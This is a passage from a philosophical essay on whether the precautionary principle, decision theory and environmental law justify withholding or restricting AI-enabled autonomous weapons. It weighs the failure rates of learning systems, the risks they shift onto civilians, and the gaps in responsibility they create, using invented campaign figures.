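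Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The essay *Precautions & nature* gives an example in which a government might control low-level exposure to carcinogens without proof that such exposure makes anyone ill.

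The *Wingspread Statement* is stronger. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up in 1998 at a conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network. It calls for precautions against threats to human health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

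Neither text is about weapons, but the table applies both to a drone that uses a learning system to find and attack enemy vehicles.

| Part | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage, such as a strike on an ambulance | Any threat to health, including minor injuries to bystanders |
| Evidence | Critics need not be certain that the drone will fail | The army has to show that the drone is safe enough |
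| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, such as more trials or a smaller area of use | Precautions chosen from the full range of alternatives, including not using the drone |

The Wingspread threshold of harm needs adjusting for military use, because every working weapon threatens human health. It should count only harm to the army's own troops and to people the army is not permitted to attack.

The two wordings can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a ministry will accept a failure rate of up to 1%. The drone has completed 3,000 trials without a failure, but 2% of real engagements will fall outside the tested conditions, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.1%, as calculated earlier. If critics had to prove that the rate was above 1%, they couldn't, because the drone has never failed a trial, so the army could deploy it. Under the Wingspread wording, the army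 has to prove that the rate is below 1%, and it withholds the drone because the upper bound is too high to show that.

Under the Rio wording, the army may not skip precautions just because nobody has proved the drone dangerous. Running 300 more trials in the missing conditions would probably cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, so the army should run them, but it might use the drone under restrictions meanwhile. If all 300 trials succeed, the bound falls to about 0.12% and the drone passes the Wingspread test too.

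According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strong wording only requires the proponent to meet a set standard of safety. Critics sometimes misread it as demanding absolute proof, which would stop nearly all new technology. But the statement contains no figure like the 1% in the example, so somebody has to choose the standard.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A manufacturer has little reason to test a drone in woodland if it can sell the drone until somebody proves it dangerous, but a strong reason if it has to prove the drone safe. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri (2007) suggests sharing the burden, so that critics offer some evidence of serious harm and proponents supply information about the activity. Critics could probably already meet their share for a drone with a radar network like SARATR-X, which did badly in unfamiliar scenes.

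### False alarms and safety margins

Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule about evidence instead of action. In ordinary science, researchers try hard to avoid false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and a disease when none exists. A regulator has more to fear from a false negative, which leaves a dangerous chemical on sale. On this view, regulators should accept more false positives to miss fewer dangers.

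A false alarm about a weapon can also lead to deaths. In the invented campaign, withholding a working system had a regret of 30 deaths and deploying a failing one had a regret of 150, so missing a danger is five times as bad as a false alarm. An army with only those two options therefore withholds the system whenever *p*, the probability of failure, is above about 0.17, even if the system is more likely to work than to fail.

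That preference for caution follows from expected loss alone, so critics can fairly call the precautionary principle redundant in such a case. The principle adds something only if the army cannot estimate *p*, or if some outcomes are so bad that the army should not trade them against ordinary gains.

Toxicologists handle gaps in their knowledge more simply, by taking the exposure that proved acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. A ministry could multiply a weapon's failure rate in testing by a fixed number before deciding whether to use it, but it would struggle to choose the number. SARATR-X made errors on 3.6% of vehicles under matched conditions, 10.8% in a new frequency band and 80.5% in new scenes. The right multiplier would have been 3 for the new band and 22 for the new scenes. For the lorries that an enemy disguised with reflectors in the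 earlier example, it would be almost 10,000.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Supporters of precaution also disagree about which decision rule expresses it. Sven Ove Hansson (1997) imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, and the lake might recover without it or die even with it. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because failing to save the lake would be the bigger mistake. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because a dead lake with contaminated water is worse than a dead lake. Hansson considered maximin the precautionary choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. In the invented campaign, minimax regret leads to restricted use and maximin leads to withholding.

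Stephen Gardiner (2006), a philosopher who writes about climate change, kept maximin but limited it to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
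4. Those outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is a family that insures its house, paying a little each year to rule out a ruinous loss.

These conditions remove two problems with maximin. First, if an army knows the chance of failure is one in a million, condition 1 is not met, and Gardiner's rule does not require it to withhold the system. Second, trials can make the probabilities known, so an objection based on the rule can lapse as evidence accumulates.

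Condition 2 excludes many cases that people might expect Gardiner's rule to cover. In the invented campaign, withholding the system guarantees that no more than 50 people die, but the system would save 30 of them if it worked. Any decent commander would care about saving those 30, so the rule does not apply. The rule also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable in itself, and it is hard to call 50 deaths acceptable.

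Condition 4 excludes fanciful disasters. Hopster lists other names for the same idea, including an "anti-paranoia requirement". A realistic outcome need not be probable, but there should be some scientific reason to take it seriously, such as a precedent or a known mechanism. A drone mistaking a bus for a troop carrier meets this condition, but a drone seizing control of another country's missiles does not unless somebody can explain how it would happen.

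The next table applies the conditions to three learning systems.

| Condition | Ship defence against missiles | Anti-personnel drone in a city | Adviser on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Little lost by forgoing the gains | No | Depends on the alternative | Probably |
| Unacceptable outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic outcome | Yes, near civilian air routes | Yes | Yes, if leaders rely on the advice |

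Ship defence is already a restricted use, but it can still go badly wrong. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly $132 million. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, notes that the ship's air-defence system worked as intended. However, its console could not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which contributed to the crew's belief that it was a military plane.

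A similar mistake by a learning system would be unacceptable, and the precedent makes it a realistic possibility. But the case fails condition 2. Withholding the system does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because a ship without a fast defence could lose its whole crew to one missile, which would also be unacceptable. A better precaution would be to switch the system on only when an attack is likely and to check its targets against civilian flight data.

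The drone in a city comes closer to meeting all four conditions. The ICRC (2026) points out that attacks on people are especially hard to keep lawful because a person's status can change rapidly just before a strike. A fighter may drop his rifle and raise his hands seconds after the drone has classified him. Testing the drone on images of people with and without rifles would reveal little about how often it would miss such a change.

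How much the army loses by withholding this drone depends on what it would use instead. If it has remotely piloted drones whose operators can watch the target until the last moment, it may lose very little, and Gardiner's rule recommends withholding. If the enemy is jamming the radio links and the army would shell the district instead, the shelling could kill far more civilians than the drone would. Anyone who argues for withholding the drone therefore has to say which weapon would replace it.

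The nuclear adviser looks like the clearest case for maximin. Nobody has a record of real nuclear crises from which to estimate how often such a system would give disastrous advice. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the same model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 24% of the escalation prompts. Officers can already draft options for a leader, so a government without the adviser would mostly lose speed.

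Yet maximin does not settle this case, because nuclear war is also possible without the adviser, perhaps after a false alarm that a good system would have caught. The worst outcome is the same whether or not the government uses the system, so the two options are equal under maximin. The government has to ask which option makes war more likely, and it may be able to answer without exact probabilities. For example, it could let the system check warning data for errors but bar it from recommending strikes, which would keep much of the possible benefit and remove the most obvious danger.

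*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions about the main cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. A ship's captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep further from the rocks without comparing worst outcomes. Applied to weapons, this approach favours a mixture of limits, monitoring and trials over a single rule for whether to deploy them.

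### When precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. A regulator who delays a drug to prevent side effects leaves patients untreated. In war, precaution seems to require both withholding an untested weapon, because it might kill civilians, and deploying it, because withholding it might lead to defeat and a massacre by the victors. Sunstein still defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

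One reply is that only new activities need justifying, which puts the burden on whoever wants to deploy the system. This works better for a food additive than for a weapon. People can go on eating the same bread if the additive is left out, but an army that keeps its old weapons will be in a different position if the enemy has changed its own.

The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) offers a more useful reply. His version starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Decision-makers then specify the threat, the standard of evidence and the precaution, and adjust these to fit one another under two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome consistent precaution. In practice, decision-makers choose a safety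 target, count any failure to meet it as harm, and adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results.

Suppose a country wants to avoid any event that kills more than 1,000 people, and it counts any conceivable chain of events as evidence of danger. A swarm of drones could conceivably start a war, and a lack of drones could conceivably invite an invasion. The precautionary principle then forbids both using the drones and withholding them, so this standard of evidence is too low. A higher standard might require direct signs of danger, such as failed tests or enemy troops massing at the border.

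Under the higher standard, a country at peace whose drones share a known flaw should withhold them, while a country with an enemy army at its border and no failed tests should deploy them. If a country faces both dangers, the principle still forbids both withholding and deploying the drones, so the country has to find a third option. It might use a few drones at a time over the front line, which could keep the harm from a malfunction below the target while still helping to stop the invasion.

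Steel's version therefore avoids paralysis, but people still have to choose the target and the standard of evidence. A government that already wants the drones could define its target entirely in terms of national defeat. The procedure would at least require the government to state that choice, which would give critics something definite to dispute.

### Peterson's contradiction

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, raised a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). Under one version of the principle he considered, one should choose whichever of two options is less likely to have a fatal outcome, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad. He proved that this conflicts with some plausible requirements of rational choice. One is, roughly, that sufficiently worse non-fatal prospects can exactly offset a small reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome.

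Suppose a "fatal" outcome is a war that kills 10,000 people. Option A has a 1 in a million chance of causing this war and otherwise kills 50 people. Option B has a 2 in a million chance and otherwise kills 20. The principle requires option A, which kills about 30 more people to save 0.01 of a life on average. It would still require option A if the 50 deaths were 500. Under the principle, then, no worsening of the ordinary result can offset the small difference in the chance of war, which conflicts with the other requirement that some worsening can.

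A defender of the principle could drop the requirement that a large enough gain can outweigh any bad outcome. Jonathan Aldred (2013) interprets Gardiner's second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain outweighs them. That may be true of nuclear war, but it is hard to believe of a drone with one small warhead. Later proofs also extend Peterson's result to cases of deep uncertainty and to losses that nobody can compare, so appealing to either does not avoid the contradiction.

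Steel's version mostly avoids the problem because it uses cost to choose among the precautions that meet the safety target. But the problem returns at the edge of the target: if the limit is a 1% failure rate, a system at 0.99% passes and one at 1.01% does not, even if the second would save many more lives.

Peterson had described a rule with a similarly sharp cutoff in 2003. It excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. In the invented campaign, a limit of 100 deaths excludes full deployment and leaves the army with restricted use or withholding. A limit of 60 leaves only withholding, and a limit of 40 excludes all three options.

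### Environmental law in weapons review

Some lawyers want to apply precaution to weapons through existing law. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, separate three kinds of uncertainty in the debate about autonomous weapons:

- Conceptual uncertainty concerns what autonomy is. At a CCW expert meeting, military experts, computer scientists and lawyers used substantially different definitions.
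- Temporal uncertainty concerns when such weapons will arrive and how their development will proceed.
- Behavioural uncertainty concerns what robots and computer systems will do in unstructured, rapidly changing surroundings.

Premise 1 concerns only behavioural uncertainty. Trials can reduce it, but they cannot settle what "autonomy" means. The other two kinds of uncertainty still affect whether anyone runs the right trials, since a ministry might not review a system that falls outside its definition of autonomy, or might not start planning tests until the system has arrived.

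Bhuta and Pantazopoulos also criticise a common definition of these weapons as machines that find, track and fire on targets without human intervention and always obey the law of war. They call such a machine a "fantastic ideal type". If diplomats debate only this perfect machine, the remaining question is whether it violates human dignity, and reasonable people disagree about that. Lawyers can say only that the weapon is lawful if the engineers' claims about it are true. Neither discussion addresses what standards the law sets for designing, testing, verifying and authorising a real weapon.

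Bhuta and Pantazopoulos propose taking those standards from international environmental law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons would be lawful, and they argue that reviewers could already consider environmental principles under it. Part of the argument would then be about a weapon's design rather than its use in battle, and there would be more time to ask what the engineers have tested.

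Saxon makes a parallel proposal and works out what three environmental principles would require. Under the preventive principle, states must use due diligence to avert significant harm, and the standard of care rises with the danger. Because Saxon classes new autonomous weapons as "ultra-hazardous", he would require constant monitoring after the first review to check that the parts of a system work together and that its operators can use the controls in the field.

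For the precautionary principle, he cites *Tatar v. Romania* (2009), a case about a gold mine that used sodium cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had a duty to assess the risk and take measures to reduce it, even though nobody had proved that exposure to the chemical caused the illnesses in question. By analogy, a government could not ignore the danger that a drone might attack ambulances just because none had yet done so.

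Saxon's third principle is that the polluter pays. He would make a weapon's main contractor compensate the victims of a malfunction and then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. Victims could hardly trace the fault themselves in a weapon like the F-35 fighter, which has 300,000 parts from more than 1,400 suppliers. This liability would also give the contractor a reason to test more carefully.

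All three principles are closer to the Rio wording than to the Wingspread one, because they require care, monitoring and compensation but do not automatically require withholding a system. Their legal force is also disputable. Saxon accepts that the precise status of the precautionary principle is uncertain, though he thinks it would be absurd to require due diligence for environmental harm but not for sophisticated weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports wide agreement that unpredictable effects can make it harder to obey the law of war. There is still disagreement over whether unpredictability should be a ground for prohibition, partly because it depends so much on context.

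### Pollution compared with an enemy

Blanchard and colleagues, citing Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, compare autonomous weapons with climate change. In both cases, many factors interact, the danger depends heavily on local conditions, and the problem needs an international response. They adapt a method from climate science that considers the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what people can do in response. A very unpredictable weapon might then be acceptable if it could do almost no damage. But they say war needs its own model of risk, because combatants and civilians have different protections and different thresholds of acceptable risk.

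Precaution has a stronger basis in war than in environmental policy in one respect, because an enemy will study a drone to find its weaknesses. A cyanide filter that passed its tests last year will probably still work, but a drone's test results may be out of date as soon as the enemy discovers a new decoy. Saxon cites a warning from Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch that testing how opposing autonomous weapons interact will be virtually impossible.

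Closing a factory does not usually expose its neighbours to attack. If Romania had shut the mine, people would have lost jobs and gold, but the cyanide would have stopped flowing. An army that withholds a weapon to protect civilians may leave them exposed to the enemy's weapons. Climate policy is a closer match than the mine, because a country that cuts its own emissions still suffers from everyone else's. But other countries do not aim their pollution at whoever has cut back the most, whereas an enemy may choose to attack a country because it has withheld a weapon.

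Secrecy causes a further problem. Environmental assessments work partly because outsiders can read them, and the Wingspread Statement calls for an open process that includes the people who may be affected. If a ministry published that its drone fails in woodland, the enemy would move its vehicles under the trees. Saxon wants more transparency in weapons reviews, but he notes that the ICRC, because of legitimate concerns about confidentiality, suggests that states share their review procedures but not their decisions. Other governments could then check whether a ministry tests its drones in woodland, but they would not learn how the drones performed.

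## Who may be exposed to an unpredictable system

The loss table for the invented campaign gave every death equal weight, but the people a failing system kills are often not the people it was meant to protect. Armies buy new weapons partly to keep their own soldiers alive. A family living beside a road that a drone patrols never agreed to the drone being there and may gain nothing if the army wins. Even if the drone reduces total deaths, the family can ask why they should bear the risk.

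### Totals and individual claims

Suppose an army of 4,000 soldiers is fighting in a district with 10,000 civilians. A new system would halve deaths among the soldiers but slightly increase civilian deaths.

| | Existing weapons | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among soldiers | 40 | 20 |
| Expected deaths among civilians | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 32 |
| Risk to each soldier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
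| Risk to each civilian | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |

Someone who judges by totals would use the system, because it saves 18 lives overall. Others think the army has to justify its choice to each person separately. On that view, a civilian can object that the army would raise her risk of death by a fifth to make other people safer, and that saving 20 soldiers does not compensate her.

Each soldier's risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points and hers would rise by only 0.02, so comparing only the largest individual gain with the largest individual loss would favour the soldiers. Her objection therefore needs further support. She can say that soldiers are legitimate targets who accept danger as part of their job, and that the army would be putting her in danger, which is worse than failing to remove a danger its soldiers already face.

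Both points have exceptions. Conscripts did not choose to serve. In a defensive war, civilians near the fighting may be citizens of the country using the weapon, and they benefit if it drives out the invader. The objection is strongest for civilians on the enemy's side of the line, who face the weapon's risks and get no protection from it.

### Simpson and Müller's two conditions

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons without relying on total harm. They accept the philosopher James Lenman's Precaution Thesis, the principle that anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected.

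The principle is illustrated by an example from Lenman in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. The table gives two of Lenman's policies, followed by two that Simpson and Müller added.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
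| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal reduction | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Shifting the risk leads to fewer deaths than the first equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, so Lenman's principle rules it out. The unequal reduction also favours some people over others, but it leaves everyone safer than they were. Simpson and Müller would prefer the larger equal reduction if it were available. When it isn't, they think even the less fortunate half could reasonably accept the unequal one.

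They compare autonomous weapons to the unequal reduction, because the weapons remove the danger to one side's soldiers while civilians on the other side still face some. For the comparison to hold, the civilians' risk has to fall as well. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions:

1. The risk to civilians must be lower than the risk from an all-human force.
2. The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

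The system that halves soldiers' deaths fails the first condition because it would kill 12 civilians instead of 10. A system that killed 9 would pass the first condition but fail the second if engineers could feasibly reduce the number to 6. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some writers reject the first condition. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin proposed that soldiers may sometimes use tactics that protect themselves at the expense of the other side's civilians, while Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, among others, have argued against this.

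Neither condition requires a perfect weapon. Engineers build a bridge to what Simpson and Müller call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that law or morality demands. A bridge might have to carry 5-ton vehicles for 100 years, for example. A weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants might meet its tolerance level too. To judge whether it did, regulators would need to know how often such errors occur over many uses, because one wrong strike would not show this, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether a malaria drug is too dangerous to sell.

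The first condition compares the weapon with soldiers rather than with peace. Simpson and Müller use the analogy of a dam above villages that already flood. The dam might burst, but the villagers are still better off if it would drown fewer people than the floods. This assumes the floods would have come anyway. If an army sends robots into a district where it would never have risked soldiers, the risk from an all-human force there was close to zero, and the robots almost certainly raise it. Simpson and Müller call it a serious worry that such weapons could make governments too ready to fight.

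A lower average risk can also hide a higher risk to some civilians. A learning system may perform worst with people and vehicles that were rare in its training. Suppose it cuts the risk of death for 9,900 residents of the district from 0.1% to 0.05% but raises it for 100 ambulance workers from 0.1% to 2%. About 7 civilians would die instead of 10, but the ambulance workers would be 20 times as likely to die as before. If Lenman's principle applies to each person, the army needs separate test results for ambulances, even if the system's overall results are good.

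### When nobody can bound the failure rate

Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether autonomous weapons would raise or lower the risk to civilians. They want governments to license the weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. This works if testing can show that the weapon is safer than soldiers, but testing may not be able to show that for a learning system.

In the earlier calculation, 3,000 trials without a failure left an upper bound of about 2.1% on the failure rate. If soldiers would attack the wrong target in 1% of the same engagements, the weapon could be much safer than they are or about twice as dangerous, so nobody can say whether it meets the first condition.

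A civilian might argue that the army should withhold the weapon until it can show that using it would lower her risk. The army could reply that withholding it leaves her facing soldiers, who may be more dangerous. Both are right about the facts, so they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. I think the civilian has the better case.

The army can run more tests on a learning system, but a civilian exposed to it can't, and she never agreed to take part in finding out how it behaves. Some civilians might prefer the system's unknown risks to the known danger from soldiers, but the army has no practical way of asking them.

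Sometimes a military can limit the risk to civilians without knowing how reliable the weapon is. If civilian vessels come within range in at most 1 of 10,000 engagements, the weapon can attack them in at most 1 of 10,000, even if it fires at everything in range. This is why Simpson and Müller's clearest cases are combat underwater, in space, between aircraft and in nearly uninhabited places.

Their examples on land depend much more on recognition. They thought it feasible that within about a decade robots could identify armoured vehicles crossing into eastern Ukraine, or the pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria. Tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. But a pick-up carrying a drilling rig might resemble one carrying a gun, and civilians also drive pick-ups, so the army would need good evidence about the robots' failure rate.

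### Lazar on risky killing

In *Risky Killing* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether the probability of killing an innocent person affects how wrong it is to have killed one. In one example, a demolition worker named Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think the building was empty and put the chance that someone was inside at 1%. In another, she had heard a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 80%.

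Most people would blame Allie more in the second version. Lazar argues that the killing itself is also a more serious wrong. One reason is respect for the victim. The other is security, which he understands as avoiding wrongful harm without depending on luck. Someone willing to go ahead at 80% would also have gone ahead at any lower probability, so Bruce's safety depended far more on luck.

The same reasoning applies to doubt about whether a target is innocent. Allie might kill a man on a roof because his camera looks like a sniper's rifle, and she wrongs him more if she was 20% sure he was a sniper than if she was 99% sure. Lazar (2015) uses this to help explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, since killing civilians in war almost always carries a greater risk of killing someone innocent.

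On this view, an army that uses a drone in a town despite repeated failures in urban trials wrongs its victims more than an army misled by good test results. But the relevant probability is whatever the person acting sincerely believes it to be. A ministry that avoided testing and sincerely believed its drone was safe would therefore commit a lesser wrong than one that ran the tests, found a 2% failure rate and used the drone anyway. Lazar leaves room to criticise people for not finding out what they should have known, and a defender of restraint needs to add that criticism. There is also no single probability by which to judge the wrong when a commander knows only that the failure rate is between 0.1% and 2.1%.

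The size of the risk also depends on what counts as one action. If each attack has a 0.1% chance of killing a civilian, an officer who orders one attack takes a small risk, but a minister who authorises 3,000 independent attacks has about a 95% chance of causing at least one such death. Judged on probability alone, the minister's decision looks far worse, although each attack carries the same risk. The difference is smaller once the benefits are considered, because 3,000 attacks should also achieve much more than one.

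### The responsibility gap

If a learning system kills someone in a way nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the "responsibility gap". It arises when a machine adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so people cannot fully predict what it will do.

Robert Sparrow (2007) used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow argued that we cannot fairly hold the designers responsible, because they built the aircraft to learn and act in ways they did not specify. He added that the commander could not control its choice either, and that a machine cannot be punished. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be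 held responsible for such killings.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the responsibility gap as the lack of an appropriate subject of punishment. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, distinguishes the gap from contingent worries such as proliferation, because some philosophers think any use of autonomous weapons creates it. Matthias's version seems more open to evidence, since the gap would narrow if people could predict the machine better.

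Simpson and Müller reply that whoever fields such a weapon is responsible for what it does. They compare the weapon to a child soldier. The children whom Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed may have been too young to bear full responsibility for killing, but this does not excuse Kony or the adults who helped him. Similarly, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone. A commander is at fault for a drone's strike on a bus if she knew the drone might make mistakes of that kind and had too little evidence that they would be rare, even if she did not foresee that particular strike.

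The charge of negligence is much weaker against people who were careful. Suppose engineers tested a drone in every condition they could think of, a regulator licensed it and the commander kept within the limits. If it then hits a bus because of an effect nobody imagined, Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame. They say the same of a bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years rainstorm. Somebody may still owe the victims compensation, as a drug company may when a worthwhile drug harms a few patients.

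The gap is therefore a poor argument against the least tested systems, because people who knowingly field one are already to blame. It applies better to a well-tested system that fails in a way no one could have foreseen, but uncertainty is a weaker reason to withhold such a system.

The Blog of the APA presents the spreading of responsibility as an advantage. Blame for a mistake might fall on an operator in one case and a defence contractor in another, which, on this view, would lighten the moral burden on soldiers.

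### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) propose to close the responsibility gap by letting armed forces use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could foresee, as Chomanski (2023) summarises it in *A Moral Bind?*. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", in which the person hopes that nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does.

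They set strict conditions. The person must accept the responsibility voluntarily, so a superior cannot order an officer to take it on, and it does not come automatically with her rank. She must understand both the technology and the place where the army will use it. Her organisation must give her information about the weapon's development, choose systems whose workings people can interpret, and assess how predictable they are. It also needs audits and a way to compensate people for mistakes.

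Even then, Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning weapons used to disable equipment or incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame would not make that acceptable. They extend this protection to enemy soldiers, who in their view give up their right not to be attacked only on the understanding that any killing will be intentional.

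Taddeo and Blanchard define a non-lethal weapon by its purpose rather than its effects. A loitering munition sent to destroy an unoccupied radar would count as non-lethal, but it might mistake a field hospital's generator for its target and kill a nurse. They respond by requiring armies to reduce the risk of lethal outcomes as far as possible. An officer's promise to take responsibility for the outcome gives the nurse's family someone to hold accountable and may make the officer more careful, but it doesn't replace the nurse's consent.

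Taddeo and Blanchard's ban on lethal use would also rule out some weapons that Simpson and Müller's conditions permit. One example is a lethal weapon that would make every civilian in a district safer than soldiers would, though its rare errors remained unpredictable. For a civilian who mainly wants to survive, the lower risk is probably worth more than having someone to blame. An enemy soldier has less reason to agree, because the weapon is meant to kill him.

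### How exposure changes the calculation

These arguments affect how an army should count the deaths that might follow if the system fails, but they don't change *p*, the probability that it fails. The next table divides the deaths in the invented campaign between soldiers and civilians, keeping the original totals.

| Option | System behaves as tested | System fails in new situations |
|---|---|---|
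| Deploy | 14 soldiers, 6 civilians | 20 soldiers, 180 civilians |
| Restricted use | 27 soldiers, 8 civilians | 45 soldiers, 25 civilians |
| Withhold | 40 soldiers, 10 civilians | 40 soldiers, 10 civilians |

The expected number of civilian deaths is 6 + 174*p* for deployment, 8 + 17*p* for restricted use and 10 for withholding. Under Simpson and Müller's first condition, the army may deploy the system only if *p* is below about 0.02, and may restrict its use only if *p* is below about 0.12. When the army counted only total deaths, those limits were 0.10 and 0.43.

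| *p* | Choice by total deaths | Civilian deaths if deployed | Civilian deaths under restrictions | Choice if civilians' risk must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Deploy | 9.5 | 8.3 | Deploy |
| 0.05 | Deploy | 14.7 | 8.9 | Restricted use |
| 0.2 | Restricted use | 40.8 | 11.4 | Withhold |

The second condition might require restrictions even in the first row, since they would lower the risk to civilians further.

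An army could instead give civilian deaths extra weight without ruling out every increase. At *p* = 0.2, restricted use is expected to save 9.4 more soldiers than withholding and to kill 1.4 more civilians. The army would then withhold the system only if it counted each civilian death as at least 6.7 soldiers' deaths. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that probabilities should reflect the evidence, and that the respect we owe to others belongs with the value of the outcomes. An officer who thinks civilian deaths are especially bad should therefore give them more weight rather than exaggerate the chance that the drone will fail.

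Another approach is to allow an action only if the probability that it wrongs someone is below a fixed threshold. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that any such threshold seems arbitrary. Lazar adds that people can get around a rule for ignoring small probabilities by dividing a possibility into smaller ones. For example, a ministry that ignored any danger below 1% could split the untested 2% of engagements into snow, smoke, new decoys and unfamiliar vehicles, at 0.5% each, and ignore them all.

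Suppose, finally, that the army's engineers can say only that *p* is between 0.02 and 0.3. The army chose restricted use for this range when it judged the options by their highest expected total. But expected civilian deaths under restricted use could be anywhere from 8.3 to 13.1, so the army cannot show that it would make civilians safer than the existing weapons do. If the army has to show this, it must withhold the system, obtain better evidence or tighten the restrictions. Restrictions that kept civilian deaths in a failure to 14 instead of 25 would be enough, because expected civilian deaths would then stay below 10 throughout the range.

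## How this differs from the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle

Suppose an army meets every demand so far. Its engineers have tested a drone in woodland, smoke and snow, the drone's restrictions hold, and the army can show that the drone endangers each civilian less than soldiers would. The five premises would then give no reason to withhold it. Many critics of autonomous weapons would still object, because they think a machine should not choose which people to kill, however well it chooses.

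### The perfect-performance test

Suppose everyone knew that a weapon made fewer errors than any soldier in every situation, including new ones. People with a conditional objection would then drop it, while people who object in principle would still object. In the same way, a defendant might refuse to let a computer sentence her because it could be biased, or because she thinks only a person should sentence another person. Proof that the computer was fairer than any judge would remove the first objection but not the second.

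An error here means an attack on someone or something that the law of war protects, such as a civilian, a wounded soldier or an ambulance. If errors also included every killing without a human decision, no autonomous weapon could perform well and the test would be useless.

The test assumes people know the weapon's error rate but not which targets it will attack. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, defines an autonomous weapon as one complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack "even when it is functioning perfectly". The background paper to the ICRC's 2021 position likewise calls all autonomous weapons unpredictable to some degree, because the user does not choose the specific target. A commander could know that a drone never attacks civilians without knowing which tank it will hit. Even if better evidence removes the worry about mistakes, nobody will have chosen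 the particular victim.

Critics sometimes present a conditional objection as an impossibility. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that machines would face great, perhaps insurmountable, difficulty in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, a task that can require reading a person's tone of voice or body language. Sparrow points out that a gravely wounded soldier, cut off from his comrades, may look to a robot just like one lying in ambush. He found it hard to imagine a computer telling them apart without human-level general intelligence. These are forecasts about technology, and the objection would lapse if a machine learned to tell the difference. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) calls such objections contingent for this reason.

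Some objections would remain even if the weapon were perfectly accurate, although they are not about the nature of the weapon. The ICRC noted in 2018 that greater distance from the battlefield might make violence easier. This concern would be answered by evidence that governments with autonomous weapons go to war no more often than other governments. Sharkey (2018), a critical review of the dignity argument, therefore divides objections into those about the limits of the technology, those about the need for human judgement, and those about the effects on stability and the likelihood of war.

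### Human dignity

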